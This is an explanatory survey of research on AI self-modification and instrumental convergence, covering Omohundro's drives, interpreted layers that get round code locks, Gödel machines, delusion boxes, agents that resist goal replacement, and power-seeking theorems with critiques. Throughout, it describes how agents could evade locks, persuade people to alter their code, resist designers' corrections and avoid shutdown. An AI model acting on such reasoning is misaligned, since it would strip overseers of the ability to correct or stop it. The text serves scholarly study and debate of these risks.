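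A sufficiently powerful system can change its own software and hardware. Omohundro argues that these changes are unusually valuable because a better algorithm improves everything the system does afterwards. Suppose a program produces one unit of work a day and can spend ten days on a change that makes it 5 per cent faster. It recovers the ten lost units after 200 further days of work. After a year, including the ten days spent on the change, it is about eight units ahead, and the gain keeps growing. Almost any long-term goal therefore gives the system a reason to improve itself, even if nobody made self-improvement one of its goals.

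A bad change could be unusually harmful, because a system whose goal was subtly altered would work towards the wrong thing for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore expects the system to study itself carefully before changing anything, to make its goals explicit and to protect them. The paper's abstract on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), adds that almost all such systems will also protect whatever measures their success. EURISKO's self-crediting rule, H59, shows why the measure matters. Omohundro's chess robot would have a similar weakness if its goal were to increase an internal count of games won, because it could just raise the count. He thought the robot would avoid this problem if its goal referred to games won in the world.

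The obvious precaution is to block the system's access to its machine code, for example through the operating system. Omohundro replies that modifying the code would still serve the system's goal, so an intelligent system will look for a way past the block, and might persuade a person to make the change. He expects a contest of measures and countermeasures.

Designers might instead build the system to dislike changing its own code. Omohundro considers this too, and thinks the system would still improve itself by other routes. It could build improved versions of itself as separate systems, use outside helpers to run better algorithms, or write an *interpreted layer*, a set of instructions stored as data that the original program reads and carries out. The system could rewrite this layer repeatedly without touching the code it dislikes changing. He says there are endless ways around such inner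 restrictions "unless they are formulated extremely carefully".

Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification*, an entry in a later online reference work, restates the argument with an explicit condition. An agent will by default form sub-goals about its code once it understands that it has code and that the code affects whether it achieves its goals. If the code contains a shutdown procedure and the agent's only aim is to make paperclips, the agent will prefer that the procedure never run, since a shutdown means fewer paperclips. According to the entry, this preference comes from running the code as written. An agent that cannot edit itself directly may still look for indirect means, such as influencing its programmers or building another agent with the code it prefers.

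In both versions, the program forms the sub-goal of getting around the lock before its code has been modified. The argument therefore assumes that fixed code can produce unanticipated sub-goals, and GPS and its successors had already provided evidence for that. If Omohundro is right, the lock gives the program another sub-goal, but a locked planner can still form all its other sub-goals even if he is wrong about self-improvement.

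### How a fixed program can follow a changing rule

The interpreted layer relies on the fact that one fixed program can run any other program that it reads as data. Alan Turing established this in the 1930s when he described a universal machine, which can simulate any other computing machine given a description of it.

Suppose a survey robot must choose between a harbour and a cave. It scores each site from 0 to 10 for usefulness, novelty and cost. The harbour gets 8, 2 and 3, and the cave gets 3, 9 and 6. For each site, the robot's program starts a total at zero and applies a table of instructions to it from top to bottom. The robot then goes to the site with the higher total. Its designers lock the program but leave the table editable.

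| Instructions in the table | Harbour | Cave | Robot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add usefulness; subtract cost | 8 − 3 = 5 | 3 − 6 = −3 | Harbour |
| Add novelty; subtract cost | 2 − 3 = −1 | 9 − 6 = 3 | Cave |
| Add usefulness; multiply by novelty; subtract cost | 8 × 2 − 3 = 13 | 3 × 9 − 6 = 21 | Cave |

The locked program is the same in all three rows, but the robot's rule for choosing what to investigate is different in each. If the designers wrote the first rule and the robot replaced it with the third, the robot would have a ranking that nobody gave it, and it would not have broken a ban on changing its program. It would still need a reason to edit the table, such as a prediction that it will find more useful sites in the long run under the new rule. As Finney pointed out, some existing standard has to favour the change.

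The table can express only simple sums, but a similar table with conditional jumps between rows and enough storage for intermediate results could hold any program. Locking the table as well would stop the robot from changing this rule, but not from writing another table elsewhere and acting on its results. To prevent this, the designers would have to restrict everything the robot can write and later follow as an instruction, which comes close to forbidding it to learn. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that there is "no sharp border" between conscious learning and adjusting one's own code.

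### A frozen language model as a general-purpose computer

A language model is less obviously an interpreter, since it predicts text and nobody designed it to execute programs. It also accepts only a limited length of input, so a deterministic model on its own is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Some computations are beyond any such machine. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, asked whether adding an outside memory would remove this limit without changing the weights.

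Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to a memory that stores values under names. A loop fetches the next prompt from memory, fills in any stored values the prompt refers to, sends it to the model, and saves whatever values the model's answer assigns. One of those values determines the next prompt, and the loop repeats until that value is "halt". Schuurmans limited the code outside the model to basic text matching and counting so that it could not do the difficult part of the computation.

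He then wrote prompts to make this arrangement simulate a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. At each step, the machine reads a symbol on its tape, writes a symbol, moves one place left or right, and enters its next state. In state A, for example, if it reads 0, it writes 0, moves right and enters state B. If it reads 1, it writes 1, moves right and stays in state A. Each prompt gives the model the rule for one state and the symbol just read. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 cases. Schuurmans tested all 29, with the model set to give the same output whenever it was given the same prompt, and every result was correct. Since no other case can come up, the model can simulate the machine until the memory runs out.

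Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, conceded that the outside text-matching code had weakened this result, and they removed both that code and the separate memory. In their version, the model reads a short stretch at the front of a long text and adds its output to the end, and the reading window moves forward one place. The text serves as memory and works as a queue. They reduced the same universal Turing machine to 2,027 rules for this queue, and found a single prompt with which Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly. Again the weights did not change. The model did need a modified procedure for generating text, because the usual one does not handle inputs longer than the window.

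Freezing a model's weights, then, does not by itself limit which computations the model can take part in. But ordinary home computers are universal in the same sense, apart from their finite memory, and they do not write themselves new goals. Universality means that a system can run a program someone gives it. It does not tell us whether the system would find a useful program or have any reason to run it. Schuurmans wrote the prompts himself. Some models failed, and he could not get reliable answers when a prompt specified both what to do if a condition held and what to do otherwise. He expected better models to have less trouble with this.

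The 2023 construction is also slow, because it needs a call to the model for every step of the simulated machine. At one call a second, a billion steps would take nearly 32 years, whereas an ordinary processor executes a billion simple instructions in about a second. A language-model agent could run a different algorithm far faster by writing a normal program and running it with its tools, if its designers allowed it. For most agents, that permission matters much more than whether the model is universal.

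### What the argument takes for granted

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects to Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system, denying that existing AI programs seek goals at all. It argues that people choose the algorithm and define the space it searches, so in a chess program the goal of winning belongs to the programmers. Omohundro could accept this and restate his argument in terms of behaviour. Salib takes this approach in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), though he rejects Omohundro's conclusion on other grounds. He writes that talk of an agent's goals and beliefs may be a metaphor, but that a capable enough agent will act as if it had them.

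The remark about the search space is a stronger objection. A chess program searches only through moves on a board, so it will not choose to edit its own code, however much the edit would improve its play. Omohundro's chess robot differs from such a program more in the actions it can consider than in its goal. Those actions have to include ones that affect computers, people and the robot itself.

To work around the ban, a system with that range of actions must also know that it is a program and be able to predict what a change to the program would do. GPS represented logical expressions and had no description of itself, so it could not have made plans about its own code. EURISKO represented its control loops, but if it could have foreseen the bugs its changes caused, it would have had good reason to leave the loops unchanged.

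Arbital notes one exception to the need for self-knowledge. A process that keeps whatever raises some measure of success may favour changes to the system's internals even if the system has no model of how they help. H59 spread its influence through EURISKO in roughly this way. But this requires some part of the system to vary and some process to select among the variants. If a ban covers every such part, the system can get round it only by planning.

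The benefits must also outweigh the drawbacks. In the example of the program that spends ten days becoming 5 per cent faster, the program comes out ahead over a year but nine units behind over a 30-day task. Trying to defeat a lock also takes time and risks someone noticing and switching the system off. A system with a short task and adequate abilities may have no reason to try. Yudkowsky had made the related point that once a system has permanently achieved a goal, its continued existence contributes nothing to that goal.

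Lastly, a system may have a reason to get past a lock but be unable to do so. GPS often set up sub-goals that it could not achieve. Omohundro's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the system is intelligent enough to find a way round. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found his arguments about useful sub-goals intuitively compelling but described them as "primarily philosophical". Omohundro gave no measurements of how often real systems try to get past a barrier, or how often they succeed, and in 2008 there were hardly any systems he could have measured.

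### Emulating a changed system

If a system cannot edit its code but can write an interpreted layer that emulates a modified version of itself, it can work out what the modified version would decide. Predicting those decisions does not by itself turn the system into the modified version.

Suppose the survey robot's designers lock the rule "add usefulness; subtract cost" together with the program, and give the robot a spare table for experiments. The robot enters the novelty rule in the spare table and finds that a robot with that rule would go to the cave. It then scores the sites by the locked rule and goes to the harbour. It has emulated the novelty rule but still acts on the original one. In the earlier arrangement, the program acted on whatever the editable table returned, so the same edit sent the robot to the cave.

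This reply works better for goals than for abilities. If the spare table contains a faster way of finding routes, the robot can run it, take the resulting route and check it against the locked rule. It then gets almost all the benefit of changing its own route-finder, except for the time lost in interpretation. Omohundro could agree, because he expected a system to seek greater efficiency while keeping its goals unchanged. A lock on the goal may therefore hold for a long time while the system becomes more capable.

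The protection can fail in two ways. First, the locked rule might itself lead the robot to hand control to the emulated version, for example if the robot predicts that a copy with the novelty rule, running on another machine, would find more useful sites. Second, the designers might be unable to keep the deciding rule separate from the robot's experiments. In the survey robot, they can put the two tables in different parts of memory. But a language model receives its instructions and its own notes as one sequence of text, so a note about how a different agent would rank the sites may affect the model's own ranking.

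## When a rational agent would want to change itself: formal results since 2003

Omohundro argued, without mathematics, that a capable system would improve itself and protect its goals. Mathematical work on self-changing agents had begun five years earlier. A mathematical model of such an agent has to specify what the agent knows about itself, which changes it can make, and how it values a future in which it has changed. Two agents that agree on every fact may disagree about whether to make the same change because they value that future differently.

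### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself. An ordinary problem solver, which need not be very good, deals with the outside world while a second process searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what is known of the environment, and a utility function, which scores the machine's prospects, in the standard case by the expected sum of all future rewards.

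The searcher produces candidate rewrites together with proofs about them. It carries out a rewrite only if a proof ends in this statement:

expected utility of switching to the rewrite now > expected utility of leaving the code as it is

If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it keeps searching, so it has to compare any rewrite it finds with everything it might find later. Suppose it has 1,000 hours left and earns one unit of reward an hour. It finds a rewrite that would delete the proof searcher but double its earnings, to 2,000 units in total. Suppose its axioms also imply that ten more hours of search will turn up a rewrite that multiplies its earnings by five. Waiting would then earn 10 + 990 × 5 = 4,960 units, so the machine cannot prove that it should switch now, and it keeps searching.

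Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine makes has a higher expected utility than waiting for another. The proof also covers changes the rewritten machine will make later, since they affect the rewrite's expected utility. The machine may replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better by the standard of the old one. Schmidhuber also describes a looser version, which accepts any rewrite that provably does no harm.

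If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine can make a bad rewrite on the basis of a valid proof. The proof requirement also does not rule out every form of cheating. The standard utility function counts reward that arrives through the machine's inputs, so if the machine could prove that seizing the source of those inputs would bring more reward than doing its task, a rewrite for that purpose would meet the requirement.

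Nobody has built the machine as specified, probably because its proof search would take too long. The searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of running time that shrinks with every added instruction. With 50 possible instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets about one part in 50<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>34</sup>, of the running time. If that program could find the proof in one second, the search might take 10<sup>34</sup> seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. The search is still optimal by a definition computer scientists often use, which ignores constant factors. Schmidhuber expected the machine to speed up its own searcher, but it first has to find a proof that it should. He left open which ready-made theorems would make a practical version possible.

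The machine could also never adopt some improvements, however much computing it had. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and the machine must ignore a rewrite if the claim that it would help is one of them. Schmidhuber fairly replies that people could not prove such a benefit either, but programmers rarely prove that a change will help. They try it and measure the result, as do the working programs later named after the Gödel machine.

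### Agents that can deceive themselves

In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) studied idealised agents whose actions can replace their own program. According to Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, this and related work showed that such an agent can avoid harming itself if it modifies itself directly and can predict how it will then behave.

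The companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), has more troubling results. Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers a vast range of possible environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI generally needs unlimited computing power. They added a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own inputs, and let the environment read and write the agent's code. They then compared four agents: one sought reward, one a set goal, one correct predictions and one new knowledge.

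Ring and Orseau report that the delusion box, which lets an agent choose its own inputs, undermined every agent they considered except the knowledge-seeker. An agent can use the box to give itself full reward, or to make its predictions come true by feeding itself something predictable. But it learns nothing about the world from inputs it made up, so an agent that seeks knowledge has little reason to use the box.

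Under reasonable conditions, the reward-seeker behaved exactly like an agent whose only task was to keep its code intact. Once it can get full reward at every step, the only thing it can still lose is the program that collects the reward. Its designers therefore would not need to forbid it from changing its code. But it could still stop doing its task without changing its code, and it would have a reason to prevent its designers from changing that code.

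### Three ways to value a changed future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what an agent does under different ways of valuing its future. At each step, their agent takes an action and observes the result. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action, given everything that has happened so far. A utility function scores each step between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores, multiplying a score *k* steps ahead by γ<sup>*k*</sup>, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that later steps count for less.

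The framework has two models of how an agent can change itself. In the first, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the policy it will use from the next step on. In the second, the agent chooses its next utility function, and its future self follows the policy that is best according to that function. In either model, the agent can stay the same by choosing the policy or utility function it already has. If the designers allow only one policy or utility function, the agent cannot modify itself, which corresponds to a perfect code restriction.

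Let *u* and π be the agent's current utility function and policy, *u*′ and π′ the ones its action would install, and *h* the history up to and including the action's result. The three types of agent value an action as follows, where E is the expected value and *V* is the value of all later steps, calculated by the same rule.

| Type of agent | Value of an action | Utility function it judges by | Policy it expects to follow |
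|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[*u*′(*h*) + γ*V*(π)] | Whichever one it will then have | The present one |
| Ignorant | E[*u*(*h*) + γ*V*(π)] | The present one | The present one |
| Realistic | E[*u*(*h*) + γ*V*(π′)] | The present one | The one it will then have |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each type. A hedonistic agent's optimal choice is to install a utility function that gives every situation the top score. An ignorant agent values modifying itself and leaving itself alone equally, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent installs only policies whose actions are as good, by its original utility function, as those its original policy would have chosen.

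They illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent types the command, but a realistic agent does not, because it foresees that its future self would no longer try to win.

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy and knows what every modification would do. Its beliefs and utility functions must also be "modification-independent", meaning that neither the world's response nor the agent's utility depends on the modification itself. This assumption fails if, for example, a trading partner will deal only with an agent that has rewritten its code so that it cannot break the bargain. The rewrite itself then changes what the agent can expect, so the theorem does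 not apply. The model also lets the agent make any modification at any time. This overstates what real systems can do, but it makes the result stronger, since an agent with fewer options has fewer ways to go wrong.

Bill Hibbard had earlier shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. His result also holds for ignorant agents, and it allows for other optimal policies that do modify themselves. Everitt and colleagues show that *every* optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. They admit that it is "nearly tautological" for a realistic agent to do well by its original utility function, since that is what it maximises. The useful part is the contrast with the other two types of agent, which designers can easily build if they ignore self-modification. The result covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic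 chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who won.

### A worked example with three deliveries

Suppose the parcel robot has three steps left. At each step it can deliver a parcel, which its utility function scores at 0.8, or stay idle, which scores 0. While making its first delivery, it can also install a new utility function that scores every step at 1. For simplicity, all three steps count equally (γ = 1), and a robot with the new function stays idle, since it gains nothing by moving.

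| Type of robot | Keep the old function | Install the new one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Install |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 | 0.8 + 0 + 0 = 0.8 | Keep |

The hedonistic robot judges each step by the function it will have afterwards, so it scores even its first delivery by the new function. The ignorant robot judges by the old function, as it should, but assumes that it will go on delivering. If it happens to install the new function, it delivers one parcel and stops, and the people waiting for the others get 0.8 instead of 2.4. Only the realistic robot foresees that installing the new function would make it stop after one parcel.

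At the second step, the realistic robot still refuses, since installing the new function would now leave it with 0.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.6. At the third step it is indifferent, because no deliveries remain for the new function to affect, and the theorem allows harmless changes of this sort.

### Whisky and gold

Leike and colleagues tested a simple form of this foresight in 2017 on agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent moves around a small grid and loses one point with every step. Reaching a gold coin earns 50 points and ends the episode. A flask of whisky worth 5 points lies on the way. Drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate, the share of moves it makes at random, to 0.9.

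If the random moves are spread evenly over the four directions, a drunk agent moves in its chosen direction only 32.5 per cent of the time, and in each of the other three 22.5 per cent of the time. On open ground, it gets about one cell closer to the gold every ten steps. The designers wanted the agent to walk round the flask, and the agent could observe whether it had drunk.

Leike and colleagues trained a learning program called Rainbow with two learning rules. Q-learning values an action as if the agent will make the best possible moves afterwards, while Sarsa uses the moves the agent actually makes, including random ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gold is four steps beyond the flask, walking round the flask adds two steps, and a drunk agent needs 30 steps on average to reach the gold from the flask. Q-learning then values drinking at 5 + 50 − 4 = 51 and walking round at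 50 − 6 = 44. Sarsa values drinking at about 5 + 50 − 30 = 25 and walking round at slightly under 44, since a sober agent also makes some random moves.

In the experiment, the Q-learning version drank the whisky and scored lower, while the Sarsa version learned to avoid it. Leike and colleagues trained each version 20 times for a million steps, discarded the worst quarter of the runs, and plotted the scores without tabulating them. They left out their other learning program, A2C, because it does not explore by making random moves at a set rate.

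Much like the ignorant robot, the Q-learning version valued the future by a policy it would not be able to follow. But this mistake was easy to avoid. Rainbow normally learns from several steps at once, and Leike and colleagues had switched this off because an agent that learned from three steps at a time quickly avoided the whisky. The agent in this test also changes one of its settings by acting in the world, not by rewriting its code. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* this setting is at least part of the agent. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) describes a later version in which the whisky instead replaces 90 per cent of the agent's chosen actions with random ones. A lock on the agent's settings might block the effect of the original whisky, but it would not block the effect of the later one.

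Researchers now give the same test to agents built on language models, as in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026). *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) described the whisky to the agent only as an "item" worth 5 points. Even an agent that values its future realistically would have good reason to pick up such an item the first time, because it has no indication that the item will change how it behaves.

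### Salib's argument for leaving well alone

A realistic agent may also be too cautious to change itself if it does not know how the change would affect its goals. Salib bases his case against self-improvement on this uncertainty. He argues that an improved AI would threaten the original for the same reason that an AI more capable than people would threaten people, which is that it might have different goals and be better at achieving them. Lawfare first published his paper in May 2024, and its examples go no further than GPT-4.

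Salib argues that an AI may fail to pass on its goals even though, unlike a person, it can copy its objective function, the formula that scored it during training, into its successor. Training may have given the AI goals that differ from that formula. Suppose an AI that makes paper clips earned its training rewards by bending metal, and came to value bending for its own sake. It trains a successor on the same formula, and the successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor scores better on the formula but competes with the original for metal. The original cannot simply copy its real goals into the successor, because they are spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

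Salib thinks that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: seeing this risk, improving itself, and making sure that a successor shares its goals. He thinks AI will most likely acquire them in that order, since most people can follow the argument about risk, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody can yet guarantee a successor's goals. He therefore predicts a pause at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems get to decide.

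This argument assumes that the AI judges the future by its present goals, as a realistic agent does. A hedonistic agent would not mind coming to love casting, and an ignorant one would not see the danger. Even for realistic agents, the argument is stronger for some changes than for others.

The risk that a change will alter an agent's goals hardly applies to small changes whose effects the agent can check. If a new sorting routine returns the same lists in half the time, the agent's goals stay the same. Salib accepts that faster hardware is fairly low-risk, although he suggests that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. A long series of small retraining steps is riskier, because each step may shift the agent's goals too little for the agent to notice.

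Exact copies have the same goals as the original, so Salib needs a separate argument for them, and he gives two. The first is that large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended. The second is that a goal may refer to the agent itself. If the parcel robot's goal is for parcels to arrive, a copy helps it, but if its goal is to deliver them itself, a copy competes with it. Salib expects goals that refer to the agent to be the norm, because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself. But a robot trained that way could have learned either goal, since both would have earned it the same rewards.

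Memory differs from the new models, copies and hardware that Salib discusses. An agent can usually delete a note it has written to itself, so it risks much less than it would by retraining. But notes are not necessarily safe. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring treat an agent's memory as part of the environment, which can therefore alter it. They show that in some environments an agent with such a memory can behave optimally only if it acts partly at random.

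The argument is weakest for an agent that can test its successor. Salib treats the problem of a successor's goals as either solved or unsolved, but a partial solution may be enough. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 100 units by staying as it is. A successor is equally likely to share the agent's goal and achieve 150, or not share it and achieve nothing. The expected value of handing over to an untested successor is 0.5 × 150 = 75, so the agent declines. Now suppose the agent has a test that passes every good successor and catches 80 per cent of the bad ones. If a successor fails, the agent deletes it and stays as it is. The expected value is now 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 115, so the agent goes ahead. With these numbers, any test that catches more than half of the bad successors would make the plan better than staying unchanged.

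Salib could answer that a successor capable enough to be worth building might also be capable enough to fool the test or resist deletion. This worry is serious for a much more capable successor, but less so for one that is only slightly better. His argument therefore gives a realistic agent good reason to avoid large, untested changes, but little reason to avoid modest improvements that it can test and undo.

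### What a lock does to each kind of agent

Suppose the parcel robot's designers lock its utility function and its policy before the first delivery. By its own estimate, the hedonistic robot loses 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 because of the lock, so it has a reason to try any way around it that would lose less than that, such as persuading a technician to install the new function. The ignorant robot has no reason to test the lock, which protects its owners from an accident that would lose them 1.6. The realistic robot would have refused the new function anyway, so the lock makes no difference to that change.

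The same realistic robot may still have a reason to get past the lock on its policy, as Omohundro argued. If a better route-finder would raise its score on each of the second and third deliveries from 0.8 to 0.9, the lock lowers its total score by 0.2.

Everitt and colleagues also describe realistic agents whose incentives conflict with their designers' wishes. Designers may want an agent to try unfamiliar actions occasionally to learn more about the world. This usually lowers its expected score, so the agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. Designers may also want the agent's utility function to change as it learns what people value. The agent may rewrite itself to stop that learning, because it judges the future by its current function. In these cases, a lock prevents changes that the agent has a real incentive to make and protects something the designers want. The lock has to cover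 the agent's learning rule but not the things that rule is supposed to update.

If the designers got the original utility function wrong and want to replace it, the realistic agent will resist for the same reason it refused to make that change itself. A ban on self-modification does not prevent this resistance, since the agent can obey the ban fully while trying to keep its designers away from its code.

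## Which sub-goals can be predicted from a goal: theorems and critics since 2012

A realistic agent tries to keep its present utility function, whatever that function rewards. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general claim, the *instrumental convergence* thesis. It holds that certain sub-goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, a robot that delivers parcels and a robot that counts birds both need a charged battery. The sub-goals usually proposed are staying in operation, keeping the same final goal, improving oneself, and gaining resources and information.

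If Bostrom is right, designers can anticipate some sub-goals without knowing much about the final goal. But Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that Bostrom's thesis combines a claim about what would be useful to agents with a claim about what they will do. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Some arguments that AI threatens humanity depend on an even stronger claim, that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

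### Taking resources from a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalized part of the thesis in 2016. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent allocates resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its utility is the sum of the values it gives to their final states. Suppose the agent does not care what happens in some region and can extract resources from it while recovering any it spends to do so. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts something from that region. The same holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

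They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Suppose a field contains 1010, a factory contains 0000, and each 1 in the factory is worth one point.

| Value of each 1 in the field | What the agent does | Points |
|---|---|---|
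| 0 | Burns all four field bits and flips all four factory bits | 4 |
| 0.25 | The same, since each burnt bit costs at most 0.25 and gains 1 | 4 |
| 2 | Burns three factory bits, fills the field with 1s and flips the last factory bit | 9 |

Without the field's energy, the agent could score only 2 points in the factory, by burning two bits and flipping the other two. Benson-Tilsen and Soares stress that the agent never leaves the field alone, even when it values the field highly. They expect people living there to dislike the result, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

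Thorstad objects that the theorems do not support this independence, because designers set the weights and could give the human region a large one. He also finds it unsurprising that agents badly treat things they don't care about, and gives the example of grinding coffee beans every morning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected their theorems to look trivial to anyone already persuaded by Omohundro. They were partly answering writers who thought powerful machines would ignore humanity because space holds plentiful resources. Their model undermines that view, because however much the agent can gain elsewhere, it still benefits from stripping the human region if doing so yields more resources than it uses. The model also allows for cooperation, but only while trade brings the agent more than taking the resources would.

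### A fork with four end states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced regions and resources with a Markov decision process, a standard model in research on learning agents. The process has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A discount rate γ again sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy collects the most discounted reward.

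Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure a state's power by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the maximum total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent has no control over its starting state. The fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step.

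Suppose a robot at a fork can go left and switch itself off permanently, or go right into a hall and choose one of three rooms to stay in forever. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the robot maximizes its long-run average reward (γ = 1), so its best choice is the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, and three of them lie to the right, so going right is optimal in three cases out of four. The power of the off state is 0.5, the average of one random number, while that of the hall is 0.75, the average of the highest of three.

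The general proof does not need random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The off state gets the 10 in six of these arrangements, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. More generally, swapping the rewards of the off state and one particular room pairs each arrangement that makes left best with a different one that makes right best. Right is therefore best in at least as many arrangements as left. Turner and colleagues count arrangements in this way when they write that something holds for "most" reward functions.

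"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concludes that if an agent can be switched off but could also stay indefinitely in at least two other states, most reward functions make it optimal in the long run to avoid being switched off. One example keeps the rules of Pac-Man but varies what earns reward. Moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while other moves leave thousands of long-run outcomes open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

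The conclusion requires an agent that follows an optimal policy and can observe the state it is in. The options behind one action must also include a relabelled copy of the options behind the other, which irregular chance events can prevent. Finally, going left must permanently rule out some options, which it would not do if the robot could wake itself up and return to the fork.

The move towards greater power is not always the one more likely to be optimal. In an example that also appears in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the move to the state with less power is optimal two times out of three. This is possible because power measures how much reward an agent can expect on average, not how often a move is best.

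### The same fork with different rewards

The three-in-four result depends on how the rewards are distributed and on how far ahead the robot looks.

| Rewards and time horizon | How often right is best |
|---|---|
| All rewards random between 0 and 1, long run | 75% |
| The same, but the three rooms always share one reward | 50% |
| The same as the first row, but the off state's reward is between 0.8 and 1 | 26% |
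| Only the off state has any reward | 0% |
| All rewards random between 0 and 1, but only the next step counts | 50% |

The 0 per cent case is consistent with the theorem. If the single reward were moved to each of the four end states in turn, three of the four arrangements would favour going right. But designers choose the arrangement deliberately, and if they reward the robot for switching off, the other three arrangements are no guide to what it will do. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

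### Agents that fall short of the best policy

Because real agents rarely follow optimal policies, Turner and colleagues also define power relative to the best policy an agent knows. In their example, the agent can go to one side and choose between two end states, or to the other and choose among three. Two of those three are practically impossible to find, because the agent would have to pick the right actions from an astronomical number of them. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that moves at random has a power of 0.5 at the start. Once it has learned to reach the three easy end states, its power is 0.75, and if it could reach all five it would be 0.83. Until it finds the two hard-to-find states, it has more power on the side with two end states than on the side with three.

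In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results about behaviour to agents that are not optimal. The decision process must be *retargetable*, meaning that changing its settings, such as the rewards, can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose the robot at the fork picks the best end state only 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent of the time. This robot is retargetable because swapping the rewards of two end states also swaps their chances of being picked. With the original random rewards, it still goes right 75 per cent of the time. A robot that tossed a coin at the fork would go right half the time, because the rewards would not affect its choice.

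Turner and Tadepalli speculated that training works similarly, with different rewards giving an agent different internal goals and most reward settings producing agents that seek power. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they proved. To apply the theorem to a training method, one would need to show that swapping the rewards redirects the trained agent in the way the theorem requires. Even then, a result about most settings would not establish what a particular setting produces.

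### What counting goals leaves out

One of Thorstad's objections replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had nine end states in the fork example, nine of the twelve end states would lie to the left, and with random rewards the robot would go left 75 per cent of the time. Thorstad argues that if agents would choose Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless, but if agents would treat all its states as equally worthless, then counting states was not a good way to predict whether they would avoid being switched off.

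The table above suggests that the number of end states matters only if their rewards can differ, so three rooms with a shared reward lose their advantage. A robot whose goal is to deliver parcels would give every state in Dreamland a reward of zero. Whether extra options attract an agent therefore depends on whether its goal rewards them differently, and designers who know the goal can predict its sub-goals better than by counting end states.

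Thorstad illustrates a related point with someone who meets an old lady and could help, insult, mug or murder her. If the true moral values of these four acts were shuffled among them, most arrangements would rank something other than helping highest, but this does not make a reasonably moral person likely to harm her. He also objects that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't.

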